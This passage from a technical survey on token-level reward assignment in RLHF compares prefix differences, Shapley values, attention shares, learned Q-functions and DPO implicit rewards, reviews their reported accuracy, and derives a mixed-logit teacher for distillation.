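The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and is usually 1 for text. Their theorem, which Chan and colleagues rely on, states that any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them. When γ is 1, this holds because each potential is added at one token and subtracted at the next, so the extra rewards for a response sum to Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt). If finished responses have a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to the prompt.

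Prefix differences fit this definition. The potential of an unfinished prefix is its reward-model score, and adding F to the usual end-of-response reward gives the RED rewards, which add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone.

By the same reasoning, a division of the score leaves the best policy unchanged, with or without a KL penalty, if the token rewards of each response add up to the original score plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. We can test this by checking that the gap between the totals of two responses to the same prompt equals the gap between their original scores. The table shows this test for the two film replies, assuming attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

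| Rule | Not / bad / end | Total | Not / good / end | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score at the end | 0 / 0 / 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 / 0 / −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Prefix differences | −0.4 / 1.2 / 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 / −0.5 / 0 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Shapley values | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.8 | −1.15 / 0.25 / 0 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Attention shares | 0.16 / 0.24 / 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.18 / −0.27 / −0.45 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
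| Attention shares plus the single score | 0.16 / 0.24 / 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.18 / −0.27 / −1.35 | −1.8 | 3.4 |
| Prefix differences, negatives set to zero | 0 / 1.2 / 0 | 1.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Chan and colleagues' basic formula divides the score among the tokens by attention and adds these shares to the original score, which doubles the difference in total reward between any two replies. The best-scoring reply stays the same, but the KL penalty counts for half as much relative to the reward. They often use a weighted average of the shares and the original score instead, which keeps the total reward equal to the original score.

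Removing negative rewards does more damage. Suppose "Amazingly" raises the score to 1.5 and "bad" then lowers it to −1. With prefix differences, the two tokens get rewards of 1.5 and −2.5, which add up to −1. Removing the negative reward leaves a total of 1.5, so "Amazingly bad" scores higher than "Not bad", although it is the worst of the three replies.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that each update goes in the right direction. PPO evaluates each token using the rewards from that token onwards, assuming that the token cannot affect earlier rewards. Prefix differences satisfy this assumption because each reward depends only on the text up to that point. The return from any token is then the final score minus the score of the prefix before it, so the prefix score works as a baseline. Li and colleagues prove that the true advantage of every token stays the same.

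Shapley values break the assumption, because the share given to "Not" depends on the word after it. Suppose the policy has written "Not" and is choosing the next word. "Bad" brings a further reward of 0.1 and "good" brings 0.25, so PPO favours "good", although "Not good" scores 1.7 lower than "Not bad". Most of the penalty falls on "Not", which is already written, so PPO leaves it out when comparing the next words. Cao and colleagues prove only that the totals are equal, which doesn't rule this out. Attention shares have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues describe them as potential-based, but their potential depends on the finished response's score and attention weights, which the prefix doesn't determine.

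Keeping part of the single score at the end reduces the problem. For film reviews and dialogue, Cao and colleagues used 80% Shapley rewards and 20% single score, which in this example would give 0.24 for "bad" and 0.02 for "good". For summaries, they used only Shapley rewards. An algorithm that gives every token the response's total, as basic GRPO does, avoids the error but gains nothing from dividing the score, because it adds the shares back together.

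### What happened in training

Chan and colleagues compared attention shares with the single score and with a control that spread the score evenly over the tokens. When GPT-2 wrote film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with attention shares, 7.21 with the single score and 6.60 with even spreading. For dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.55, 5.78 and 6.44 respectively. Even spreading achieved most of the dialogue gain without using information about which tokens mattered. An automated judge preferred the replies of the model trained with attention shares to those of the model trained with the single score 69% of the time, but this comparison did not include even spreading.

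Attention shares did worse when other researchers tested them. In question-answering experiments by Li and colleagues, the original LLaMA reached a reward of −0.43 with attention shares, 1.46 with ordinary PPO and 3.48 with prefix differences. Llama 3 reached 2.48, 3.97 and 5.63, respectively.

Prefix differences also raised the reward on a third model, Qwen2.5, but the answers did not clearly improve with the reward. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before training. Prefix differences widened the margin of wins over losses from 2 to 39 percentage points on the original LLaMA and from 12.5 to 13 on Llama 3, but narrowed it from 6.5 to 5 on Qwen2.5. For summaries, the margin grew on two of the three models.

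Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the rewards' variation within a response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. Training on these noisy rewards still worked better than training on a single score for the whole response. Prefix scores apparently don't have to be accurate to help, which weakens Zhang's objection. However, random noise is a milder problem than a reward model that is consistently wrong about certain prefixes.

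SCAR reached higher test rewards than the single score on all three tasks, with 9.27 against 6.86 for film reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 for summaries and 7.31 against 6.93 for dialogue. Language-model judges preferred its summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 61% of the time and its dialogue replies 56% of the time. They preferred SCAR's outputs to those from attention shares 60% of the time for summaries and 55% for dialogue. SCAR achieved these gains even though its individual updates may contain errors. Cao and colleagues did not compare it with prefix differences, which require much less computation.

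### Dividing by sentence, then by token

In S2T-RLHF, Chen and colleagues divide the score among sentences, then among tokens. They create up to three variants of each sentence, each with one word deleted, and record how the reward and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning change. A regression on these changes estimates which shifts in meaning affect the reward. A bargaining formula from game theory turns the estimates into a positive share for each sentence, and a small network, trained alongside the policy, divides that share among the sentence's tokens. A ten-sentence response needs up to 30 extra reward-model scores.

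In practice, the method multiplies the usual advantage of each token by

1 − m + m · clip( w / w̄ )

where w is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, clip limits extreme values, and m sets how far the multiplier can depart from 1. The multiplier is never negative, so good sentences in a poor response are still penalised, as they are with attention shares. It also depends on the finished response, so the shaping theorem doesn't protect the best policy.

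When 9-billion-parameter Gemma models were trained on dialogue, GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF to ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons and ordinary RLHF in 36.5%. S2T-RLHF beat SCAR by a smaller margin, about 48% to 43%. It also beat a version that used only sentence shares by 54.5% to 35.4%, and one that used only token shares by about 49% to 42%, so token shares seem to contribute more to quality than sentence shares do. The stronger argument for sentence shares is that the token-only version was more likely to become unstable early in training under aggressive settings.

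### Learning a value for each token

Instead of dividing up an existing score, researchers can train a model to judge tokens directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, train one called Q-RM on ordinary preference pairs. It is named after the Q-function, which gives the expected return after choosing a particular token at a particular prefix. Q-RM assigns each prefix and token a number Z, and training fits

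P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β · [ average Z over y⁺ − average Z over y⁻ ] − c )

with β set to 0.2 and the constant c to 2.

The link to the Q-function comes from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy. In this version, β times the log-probability that the best policy gives a token equals the token's Q-value minus the value of the prefix. Chen and colleagues treat Z as that policy's logits. Converting logits to log-probabilities normally requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, but they drop the sum by assuming that the best policy is nearly deterministic at every token.

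Each Z estimates all future reward, so training uses it as the token's return without adding the Z values of later tokens. The test of totals therefore doesn't apply, and the policy learns the right goal only if Z is accurate. The preference pairs constrain only the average Z over a response, and many different sets of token values could give the same average.

The results are nevertheless good. On two mathematics benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE averaged 53.3% with Q-RM, 48.6% with a response-level reward model and 45.8% with attention shares. REINFORCE with groups of four responses, the best response-level method tested, reached 50.3%, about three points below Q-RM. On instruction following, Q-RM's win rate against GPT-4 was 29.3%, compared with 26.4% for the response-level model, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

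Q-RM was less accurate than the response-level model at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, yet it trained a better policy, so accuracy on whole responses is a poor guide to how useful token scores are. The main drawback is that the method needs an extra model, which had 70 billion parameters in these experiments. The model's mathematics training pairs came from sampling 108 answers to each question.

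### Scores for the words not chosen

The table compares these methods with DPO's implicit reward.

| Method | Needs | Extra cost | Keeps the best policy? | Scores the whole vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span labels | People to mark errors | About six minutes per answer | No, sets a new goal | No |
| Attention shares | Access to the reward model's weights | Almost none | Yes, but updates can mislead | No |
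| Prefix differences | A reward model that can score prefixes | Very small | Yes | Only one token at a time |
| Shapley values | A reward model that can score text with gaps | High for tokens, lower for phrases | Yes, but updates can mislead | No |
| Sentence, then token | A reward model and a small network | Up to three scores per sentence | Not guaranteed | No |
| Learned Q-function | Preference pairs | Training and running another model | Only if accurate | Only one token at a time |
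| Implicit reward | A preference-trained model and a reference model | Running both models | Yes, in theory | Yes |

The last column matters for distillation because even the chosen token's probability under the teacher depends on the scores of all the alternatives. Suppose that after "Not" the reference model considers "bad" and "good" equally likely, β is 1 and "bad" has a score of 1.2. The teacher then gives "bad" a probability of 0.85 if "good" has a score of −0.5, but only 0.31 if "good" has a score of 2.

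Attention and Shapley shares score only the tokens in a finished response. Prefix differences can also score the alternative tokens at each position, but the reward model has to evaluate each alternative separately. Scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at every position of a 100-token response would take about five million evaluations. Q-RM, as Chen and colleagues define it, also scores one candidate token at a time. The implicit reward avoids this because it compares the probabilities of two language models, and each model outputs probabilities for its whole vocabulary in a single pass.

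## Token rewards from a preference-trained model and their accuracy

The implicit reward's token scores come from training on comparisons of whole responses. We can work out mathematically what a single token's score means if that training is perfect, but we need experiments to find out how accurate the score is in a real model. Most of these experiments have tested only whole responses.

### An advantage for each token

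The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeat it one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a true reward r, which may be zero everywhere except at the end. Let V be the value of a prefix under the best possible policy: the average reward still to come, minus the KL charges still to come. A finished response has a value of zero. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective then gives each token the probability

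π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · exp( [ r + V(next prefix) − V(prefix) ] / β )

This is the formula from which DPO starts, applied to a single choice. The token's reward now includes the value of the prefix it leads to, and V(prefix) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

β · log [ π*(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) ] = r + V(next prefix) − V(prefix)

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward, and the right-hand side is its advantage, excluding the token's own KL penalty. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) defines the log-ratio as an advantage. The intermediate values cancel when summed over a whole response, as with any potential-based shaping, so the implicit rewards add up to the total true reward minus V(prompt).

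A small example shows how this differs from the raw reward. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either "good" or "bad", and the reference model picks each with equal probability. The reward arrives at the end and is ln 9, or 2.20, if both tokens are good and zero otherwise. With β = 1, the best policy makes "good good" nine times as likely as each of the other three responses, giving it probability 9/12 and the others 1/12 each.

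| Token | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" first | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.51 |
| "bad" first | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | −1.10 |
| "good" after "good" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| "bad" after "good" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.61 |
| either token after "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first "good" gets a reward of 0.51, although its true reward is zero, because it raises the value of the prefix from 1.10 to 1.61. The second "good" gets only 0.59 of the 2.20 that arrives with it, because the other 1.61 was already expected. A bad second token gets −1.61, the full value of the prefix, while the good first token keeps its 0.51. If each response got only a single score, "good bad" and "bad bad" would both get zero, and training would treat their first tokens alike.

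Because each implicit reward already reflects later consequences, it can be used to evaluate a single choice of token before the response is complete. The teacher distributions in later sections depend on this property.

### What preference pairs leave open

These values are correct only if the model has learned the right total for every possible response. Real datasets contain a few responses per prompt, and the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two sums of log-ratios.

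Suppose the data for the two-token example only include comparisons between "good good" and "bad bad". Under the best policy, the implicit rewards of these responses total 1.10 and −1.10, a gap of 2.20. A policy that starts with "good" 90% of the time and then picks the second token at random has totals of 0.59 and −1.61, which is also a gap of 2.20. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, but the alternative policy gives the second "good" no credit. A comparison between "good good" and "good bad" would reveal the mistake, because those responses differ only in the second token.

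Two responses to a real prompt usually diverge within a few words, so few pairs isolate a particular token. How the model divides credit among tokens therefore depends on how it generalises across prompts. If invented dates appear in many rejected responses, surrounded by different text each time, the model may learn to give the dates themselves low rewards. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this compositional generalisation and says that DPO models manage it "to some extent".

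Even unlimited comparisons would not reveal the true reward of each token. Rafailov and colleagues prove that token rewards which differ only by potential-based shaping produce identical preferences. We can't tell from people's choices whether they valued the first "good", the second, or only the combination. The implicit reward is still unique for a given set of response totals, because it always takes the form of an advantage and only one advantage fits those totals.

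The pairs also don't fix the scale of the log-ratios. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two totals widens. The size of the log-ratios therefore depends partly on how long and how fast the model trained. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) uses the log-ratio between a heavily trained policy and its starting point as an advantage for each token, and standardises it first because it is sensitive to scale.

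### Accuracy on whole responses

Researchers usually test a reward by checking how often it ranks the preferred response of a held-out pair higher. For the implicit reward, they add up the log-ratios of each response's tokens. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with ordinary ("explicit") reward models. They trained both kinds from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets.

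On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of runs. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Its average accuracy on those datasets was higher for all nine combinations of model and training data, by between 1 and 4.9 points. Across all the changes of data tested, the implicit reward model was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 points at worst.

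The implicit reward did better on some tests when Lin and colleagues trained the smallest model on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. It was about a point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the other datasets, and it averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of harder tests, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. With the other two training datasets, the explicit model scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

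The implicit reward also did worse when Lin and colleagues kept the prompts and changed only the model that wrote the responses. On-policy distillation involves the same change, since it applies the reward to text the student has just written. The lost accuracy also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO on the smallest model. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after ordinary DPO, and two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

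Those models are small and old by now. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with six newer models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on what changed between training and testing. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
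| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards do not always generalise worse than explicit ones. The implicit reward's biggest failure was on a second set of mathematics problems, where it did little better than guessing, but it was 10 points more accurate than the explicit model when both moved from chat to mathematics and code.

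### Why the exact words matter

The two kinds of reward model can use the same data, loss and starting model. Razin and colleagues attribute their difference in accuracy to the implicit reward being computed from the probabilities of particular tokens.

Suppose that people prefer the one-word reply "Yes" to "No". The reference model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.3 each, and "No" and "Never" 0.2 each. Training raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The probabilities become 0.59 for "Yes", 0.22 for "Sure", 0.05 for "No" and 0.14 for "Never". With β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.67 for "Yes", −1.33 for "No", and −0.33 for "Sure" and "Never". "Sure" means the same as "Yes", but it loses probability to "Yes" and gets the same reward as "Never".

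An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the finished response. If the model represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, a training step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this difference between explicit and implicit rewards for one-token responses, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed during training. Under this assumption, the implicit reward ranks tokens absent from the training data with exactly 50% accuracy, however good the representations are. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

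With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, using four handwritten replies that agree and four that disagree. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. Their analysis suggests that training on a preferred reply can lower the score of a paraphrase, especially when either wording would have been likely in the other's place. Similarly, training can raise the scores of paraphrases of rejected replies.

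They also tested a popular rival explanation, that an implicit reward model must learn to write good responses while an explicit one only has to recognise them. They trained both kinds to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point once. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, although it could not produce a single correct cycle. Dropping the reference model from the formula did not explain the gap either.

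This weakness matters for distillation because the teacher uses scores for the whole vocabulary, including many tokens that never followed a similar prefix in the preference data. A low score for "Sure" does little harm if the policy outputs "Yes" instead. Harm is more likely at prefixes where the preference data never contained the best next word, because the reward then has little basis for ranking the alternatives. Chen and colleagues designed Q-RM to separate token scoring from text generation.

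### Length

Adding up log-ratios also ties the score to the length of the response. At any prefix, the average implicit reward of a token is

−β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ) if the reference model picks the token

+β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) if the preference-trained model π picks it

A KL divergence is never negative, so each extra token tends to lower the total reward of a response written by the reference model and raise the total reward of one written by the preference-trained model. If both divergences are 0.02 per token and β is 0.1, 400 extra tokens shift the total by 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that shift changes the predicted preference between two otherwise evenly matched responses from 50% to 69%.

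For a perfectly trained model, the total still equals the true reward minus a constant, so this drift is not an error. But real training also changes probabilities in ways unrelated to quality. Those changes add to the divergence too, so their effect on the score grows with length.

The negative drift explains why the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses often both fall during DPO training, even as the gap between them widens. This pattern had puzzled people who use DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble text from the reference model, so their average log-ratio has to fall as the policy moves away from that model.

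Searching hard for high-reward text can also make the text too long. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then generated summaries with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and favours the most probable. In their theory, this amounts to searching for a high reward. Tracking five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. Tracking more made the summaries far longer and lowered the win rate. They interpreted this as a sign of over-optimisation.

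Dividing the total by the number of tokens reduces the length effect, but the average no longer corresponds to the total reward in the derivation, so adding safe, mildly positive tokens can raise a response's average.

### Replacing the reference with a reverse-trained model

Another way to improve the implicit reward is to change what the preference-trained model is compared with. A reverse-trained model starts from the same place and has the same preference training, but with preferred and rejected responses swapped. Writing π⁺ for the normal model and π⁻ for the reverse-trained one, the contrastive reward is

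β · log [ π⁺(token | prefix) / π⁻(token | prefix) ]

TIS-DPO, a 2024 method that weights tokens differently in DPO training, introduced this pairing of oppositely trained models. AlignDistil later used the pairing to build a teacher.

The contrastive reward equals the implicit reward from π⁺ minus that from π⁻, because the reference probabilities cancel. It therefore combines two reward models, one trained to favour good responses and one trained to favour bad ones. The table shows the contrastive reward for the two-token example, assuming both models are trained perfectly.

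| Token | Implicit reward from π⁺ | Implicit reward from π⁻ | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" first | 0.51 | −0.34 | 0.85 |
| "bad" first | −1.10 | 0.25 | −1.35 |
| "good" after "good" | 0.59 | −1.61 | 2.20 |
| "bad" after "good" | −1.61 | 0.59 | −2.20 |
| either token after "bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Good good" now scores 4.39 more than any other response, twice the original gap of 2.20. The first "good" gets 28% of the total for "good good", down from 46%. This is because a policy optimised to do badly loses little by starting with "good", as it can still spoil the response with its second token. The contrastive reward therefore differs from a doubled advantage, but the additional terms depend only on the prefixes before and after each token, so by the shaping theorem the best policy is the one for a doubled true reward.

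In practice, the subtraction may help by removing errors that both models share. For example, if both training runs make ordinary reference text less likely, the subtraction cancels much of that drift and some of the length effect. It is less likely to fix the dependence on exact words. In the "Yes" and "No" example, swapping the labels lowers the logit of "Yes" and raises that of "No", but "Sure" and "Never" still get equal scores.

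AlignDistil's accuracy test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1,000 pairs each from the training and test sets of UltraFeedback.

| Reward | Accuracy on training pairs (%) | Accuracy on test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 70.41 | 71.19 |
| Implicit reward | 72.85 | 69.53 |
| Contrastive reward | 74.71 | 71.29 |

With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. On the test set, the contrastive reward beats the explicit model by only one pair, so the two are tied. It beats the plain implicit reward by about 18 pairs, but if those two rewards disagreed on 150 pairs and were equally likely to be right on each, a gap of around 12 pairs would be normal. The test accuracy alone is therefore only weak evidence that the contrast helps.

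The policies trained on the two rewards give some further support for the contrastive reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, the length-controlled win rate was 19.45% with the contrastive reward and 16.51% with the plain one. The evidence still comes from one small model and one dataset, with test pairs from the same source as the training pairs, so it doesn't show whether the contrastive reward is also more accurate on paraphrases or on responses from a different model.

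### Evidence about individual tokens

None of these accuracies measures the token scores directly, because a reward can rank whole responses well and still credit the wrong words. The best-known evidence on token scores is a handful of examples from Rafailov and colleagues. In one, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards of their DPO model identified the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. The model also identified the second error with the first already in its context. Rafailov and colleagues describe this result as an early sign and call for a larger study.

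*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) measures how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities differ between two prompts, one containing a fact about the user, such as a preference for mornings, and one with that field empty. It then changes a word that conflicts with the fact to one that fits, to check whether the probabilities shift at that word in particular. They did, but the two policies differed only in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn the distinction from preference pairs.

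Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked each token's implicit reward through a DPO run and found that the set of tokens with the largest rewards changed considerably between early and late training. Their method turns these rewards into a weight for each token. In a separate run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

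Over the second half of training, the variation in each token's implicit reward closely followed the reference model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens (rank correlation 0.86). The scores are therefore least stable where the reference model gave several tokens similar probabilities, which is also where most of the real choices in a response are made. The relationship weakened for tokens with large rewards, so large scores may be more dependable than small ones. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a stable score can be wrong and a score may change because the model is learning.

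Zhao and colleagues note that others have found that the implicit reward overweights punctuation and line breaks. They suggest that this is a temporary effect of early training. Their results on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters are consistent with this. Weighting tokens by fixed scores raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 41.7% to 42.3%, while weights updated during training raised it to 47.2%. But with the updated weights, its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.0 to 7.4. Better training results also don't prove that the method gave the most weight to the right tokens.

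The most direct way to test token rewards is to let a model continue from different next tokens and compare the resulting responses. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier diagnostic that estimates the Q-value of selected tokens by repeatedly sampling continuations after each one. The diagnostic then compares the direction in which distillation pushes the logits with the direction that would raise the reward. It takes too much compute to run at every token, but a developer could run it on a sample.

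### Checking the scores before training on them

The checks below are ordered roughly from fewest to most resources required. Each should include the plain implicit reward, the contrastive reward and, where possible, an explicit reward model.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs, including pairs written by the policy that will be trained. About 2,100 pairs are needed for a standard error of 1 point at 70% accuracy. Report the results separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A large difference between the two groups suggests a length bias.

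2. Reword both responses in each pair without changing their meaning, and measure accuracy again. A large drop means that the reward depends on particular words. A drop towards or below 50% is a reason not to trust the scores of words that are rare in the preference data.

3. Introduce one known error into each of several hundred good responses, and record how much the score changes at the altered words and elsewhere. Make harmless substitutions in the same places as a control. Scores after the error may also change for good reason. In the two-token example, a good second token is worth 0.59 after "good" and nothing after "bad".

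4. Test the scores on solutions with labelled mistakes. *ProcessBench* (2024) asks for the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, and *PRMBench* (2025) has 83,456 step labels covering 6,216 problems. Add up the token rewards within each step and flag the first step whose total falls below a threshold chosen on other data. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct ones. A method that gets 40% of the first kind and 80% of the second scores 53%, and one that never flags anything scores zero. Run the reference model's log-probability through the same test, because errors may stand out simply as unlikely text.

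5. Recompute the token scores with a later checkpoint and with a second training run that uses a different random seed. Check how many of the top-scoring fifth of tokens stay the same, and treat an overlap near 20% as noise.

6. Sample continuations at perhaps 100 prefixes. At each one, choose two plausible next tokens, let the preference-trained model finish the response many times from each, and score the results with a checker or judge that played no part in the preference training. Subtract the KL charges for the tokens after the choice, then see whether the token with the higher implicit reward also has the higher average return. V(prefix) is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, then 200 continuations per token give the difference a standard error of 0.1, and 100 prefixes require 40,000 continuations.

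The last check should cover prefixes where the reference model was uncertain and tokens with both large and small scores. If the ranking holds only for large scores, a developer can still use those scores and keep the policy close to the reference model elsewhere. If the ranking fails for large scores too, good accuracy on whole responses does not justify using the token scores.

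## Building a teacher distribution from two models

Both models behind the implicit reward assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so a developer can combine them into a teacher distribution at any prefix. In AlignDistil, Zhang and colleagues derive such a teacher from the RLHF objective and state that matching it token by token is equivalent to RLHF with the implicit reward. Their formula gives the best next-token probabilities for any prefix considered alone, but it ignores how each token affects later choices. The claimed equivalence therefore generally fails unless the teacher is the preference-trained model itself.

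### From the RLHF objective to mixed logits

Preference training and RLHF each have a KL coefficient, and the two can differ. Let β₀ be the coefficient used in preference training and β the one for the new round of training. With the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score, the RLHF objective becomes

maximise: average of β₀ · log [ π_pref(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

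where π_pref is the preference-trained model. Both logarithms split into one term per token. Dividing a token's terms by β, writing λ for β₀/β and collecting the two reference terms gives

λ · log π_pref(token | prefix) + (1 − λ) · log π_ref(token | prefix) − log π(token | prefix)

The first two terms don't involve the policy. Together they score each candidate token, much as a log-probability would, except that the exponentials of these scores need not add up to one. Their total is

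Z(prefix) = Σ π_pref(token | prefix)^λ · π_ref(token | prefix)^(1−λ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Dividing by this total produces a proper distribution, the teacher:

q(token | prefix) = π_pref(token | prefix)^λ · π_ref(token | prefix)^(1−λ) / Z(prefix)

The contribution of each token is now log q − log π + log Z(prefix). Averaged over the policy's own choice of token, log q − log π is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. The full objective is therefore

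maximise: β · average of Σ [ log Z(prefix) − KL( π ‖ q ) ]

where the sum runs over the prefixes of the response. At any one prefix, log Z is a fixed number, so the best the policy can do there is to copy q. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues leaves out log Z altogether and equates RLHF with minimising β times the summed KL divergences.

In practice, the teacher takes one line of code. The computer runs both models on the prefix, mixes their logits and applies the softmax function:

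teacher logits = λ · z_pref + (1 − λ) · z_ref

Mixing logits gives the same result as mixing log-probabilities because, at a given prefix, the two differ by the same amount for every token, and such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. The models need to share a vocabulary. The mixture can also be written as z_pref + (λ − 1) · (z_pref − z_ref), which starts at the preference-trained model and moves along the line from the reference model through it. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a model's internal representations instead of its logits.

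Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the preference-trained model. At λ = 2, the unnormalised scores are 0.6² / 0.5 = 0.72, 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.30 and 0.1² / 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing each score by their sum, 1.07, gives the last row of the table.

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
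| 0 (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.989 |
| 1 (preference-trained model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.07 |

If preference training used β₀ = 0.1, then λ = 2 corresponds to β = 0.05, a weaker pull towards the reference model, and λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 0.2, a stronger one. Preference training did not change the second token's probability of 0.3, so its unnormalised score is 0.30 at every λ. At λ = 2, the unnormalised scores sum to more than one, so normalising lowers the token's probability to 0.28.

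### The same mixture in generalised on-policy distillation

Yang and colleagues start from on-policy distillation written as RLHF and multiply its reward, the teacher's log-ratio, by λ:

maximise: average of λ · log [ π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref )

This is the AlignDistil objective divided by β, with the original teacher model π_T in place of π_pref. In the experiments on models of equal size, π_T came from reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers. The identity therefore doesn't depend on preference pairs. Any two models with a common vocabulary will work, although the difference between them has to be worth learning.

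Yang and colleagues give the solution as

log π(y | x) = λ · log π_T(y | x) + (1 − λ) · log π_ref(y | x)

This is correct up to an omitted constant for each prompt. It describes complete responses, so it doesn't imply that the best policy mixes the two models in the same way at every token.

Their training procedure nevertheless adjusts each token using only the immediate signal λ · log π_T + (1 − λ) · log π_ref − log π, and ignores the token's effect on later ones. This signal equals log q − log π + log Z(prefix). The log Z(prefix) term is the same whichever token the policy picks, so it acts like a baseline and doesn't change the average update. In practice, both methods therefore pull the policy towards q.

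### The missing normaliser

Zhang and colleagues drop log Z in two steps of their proof. When they replace log-probabilities with logits, they collect the leftover normalisers into one symbol, call it a constant and say that it "has no influence on the expectation". When they turn the mixed logits back into log-probabilities, they drop the new normaliser that appears. Together, the dropped terms make up log Z(prefix).

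Log Z is constant across the tokens that could follow a prefix, but it varies between prefixes. The policy's earlier choices determine which prefixes occur, so the policy can change the average of log Z, and a policy that maximises the full objective will do so.

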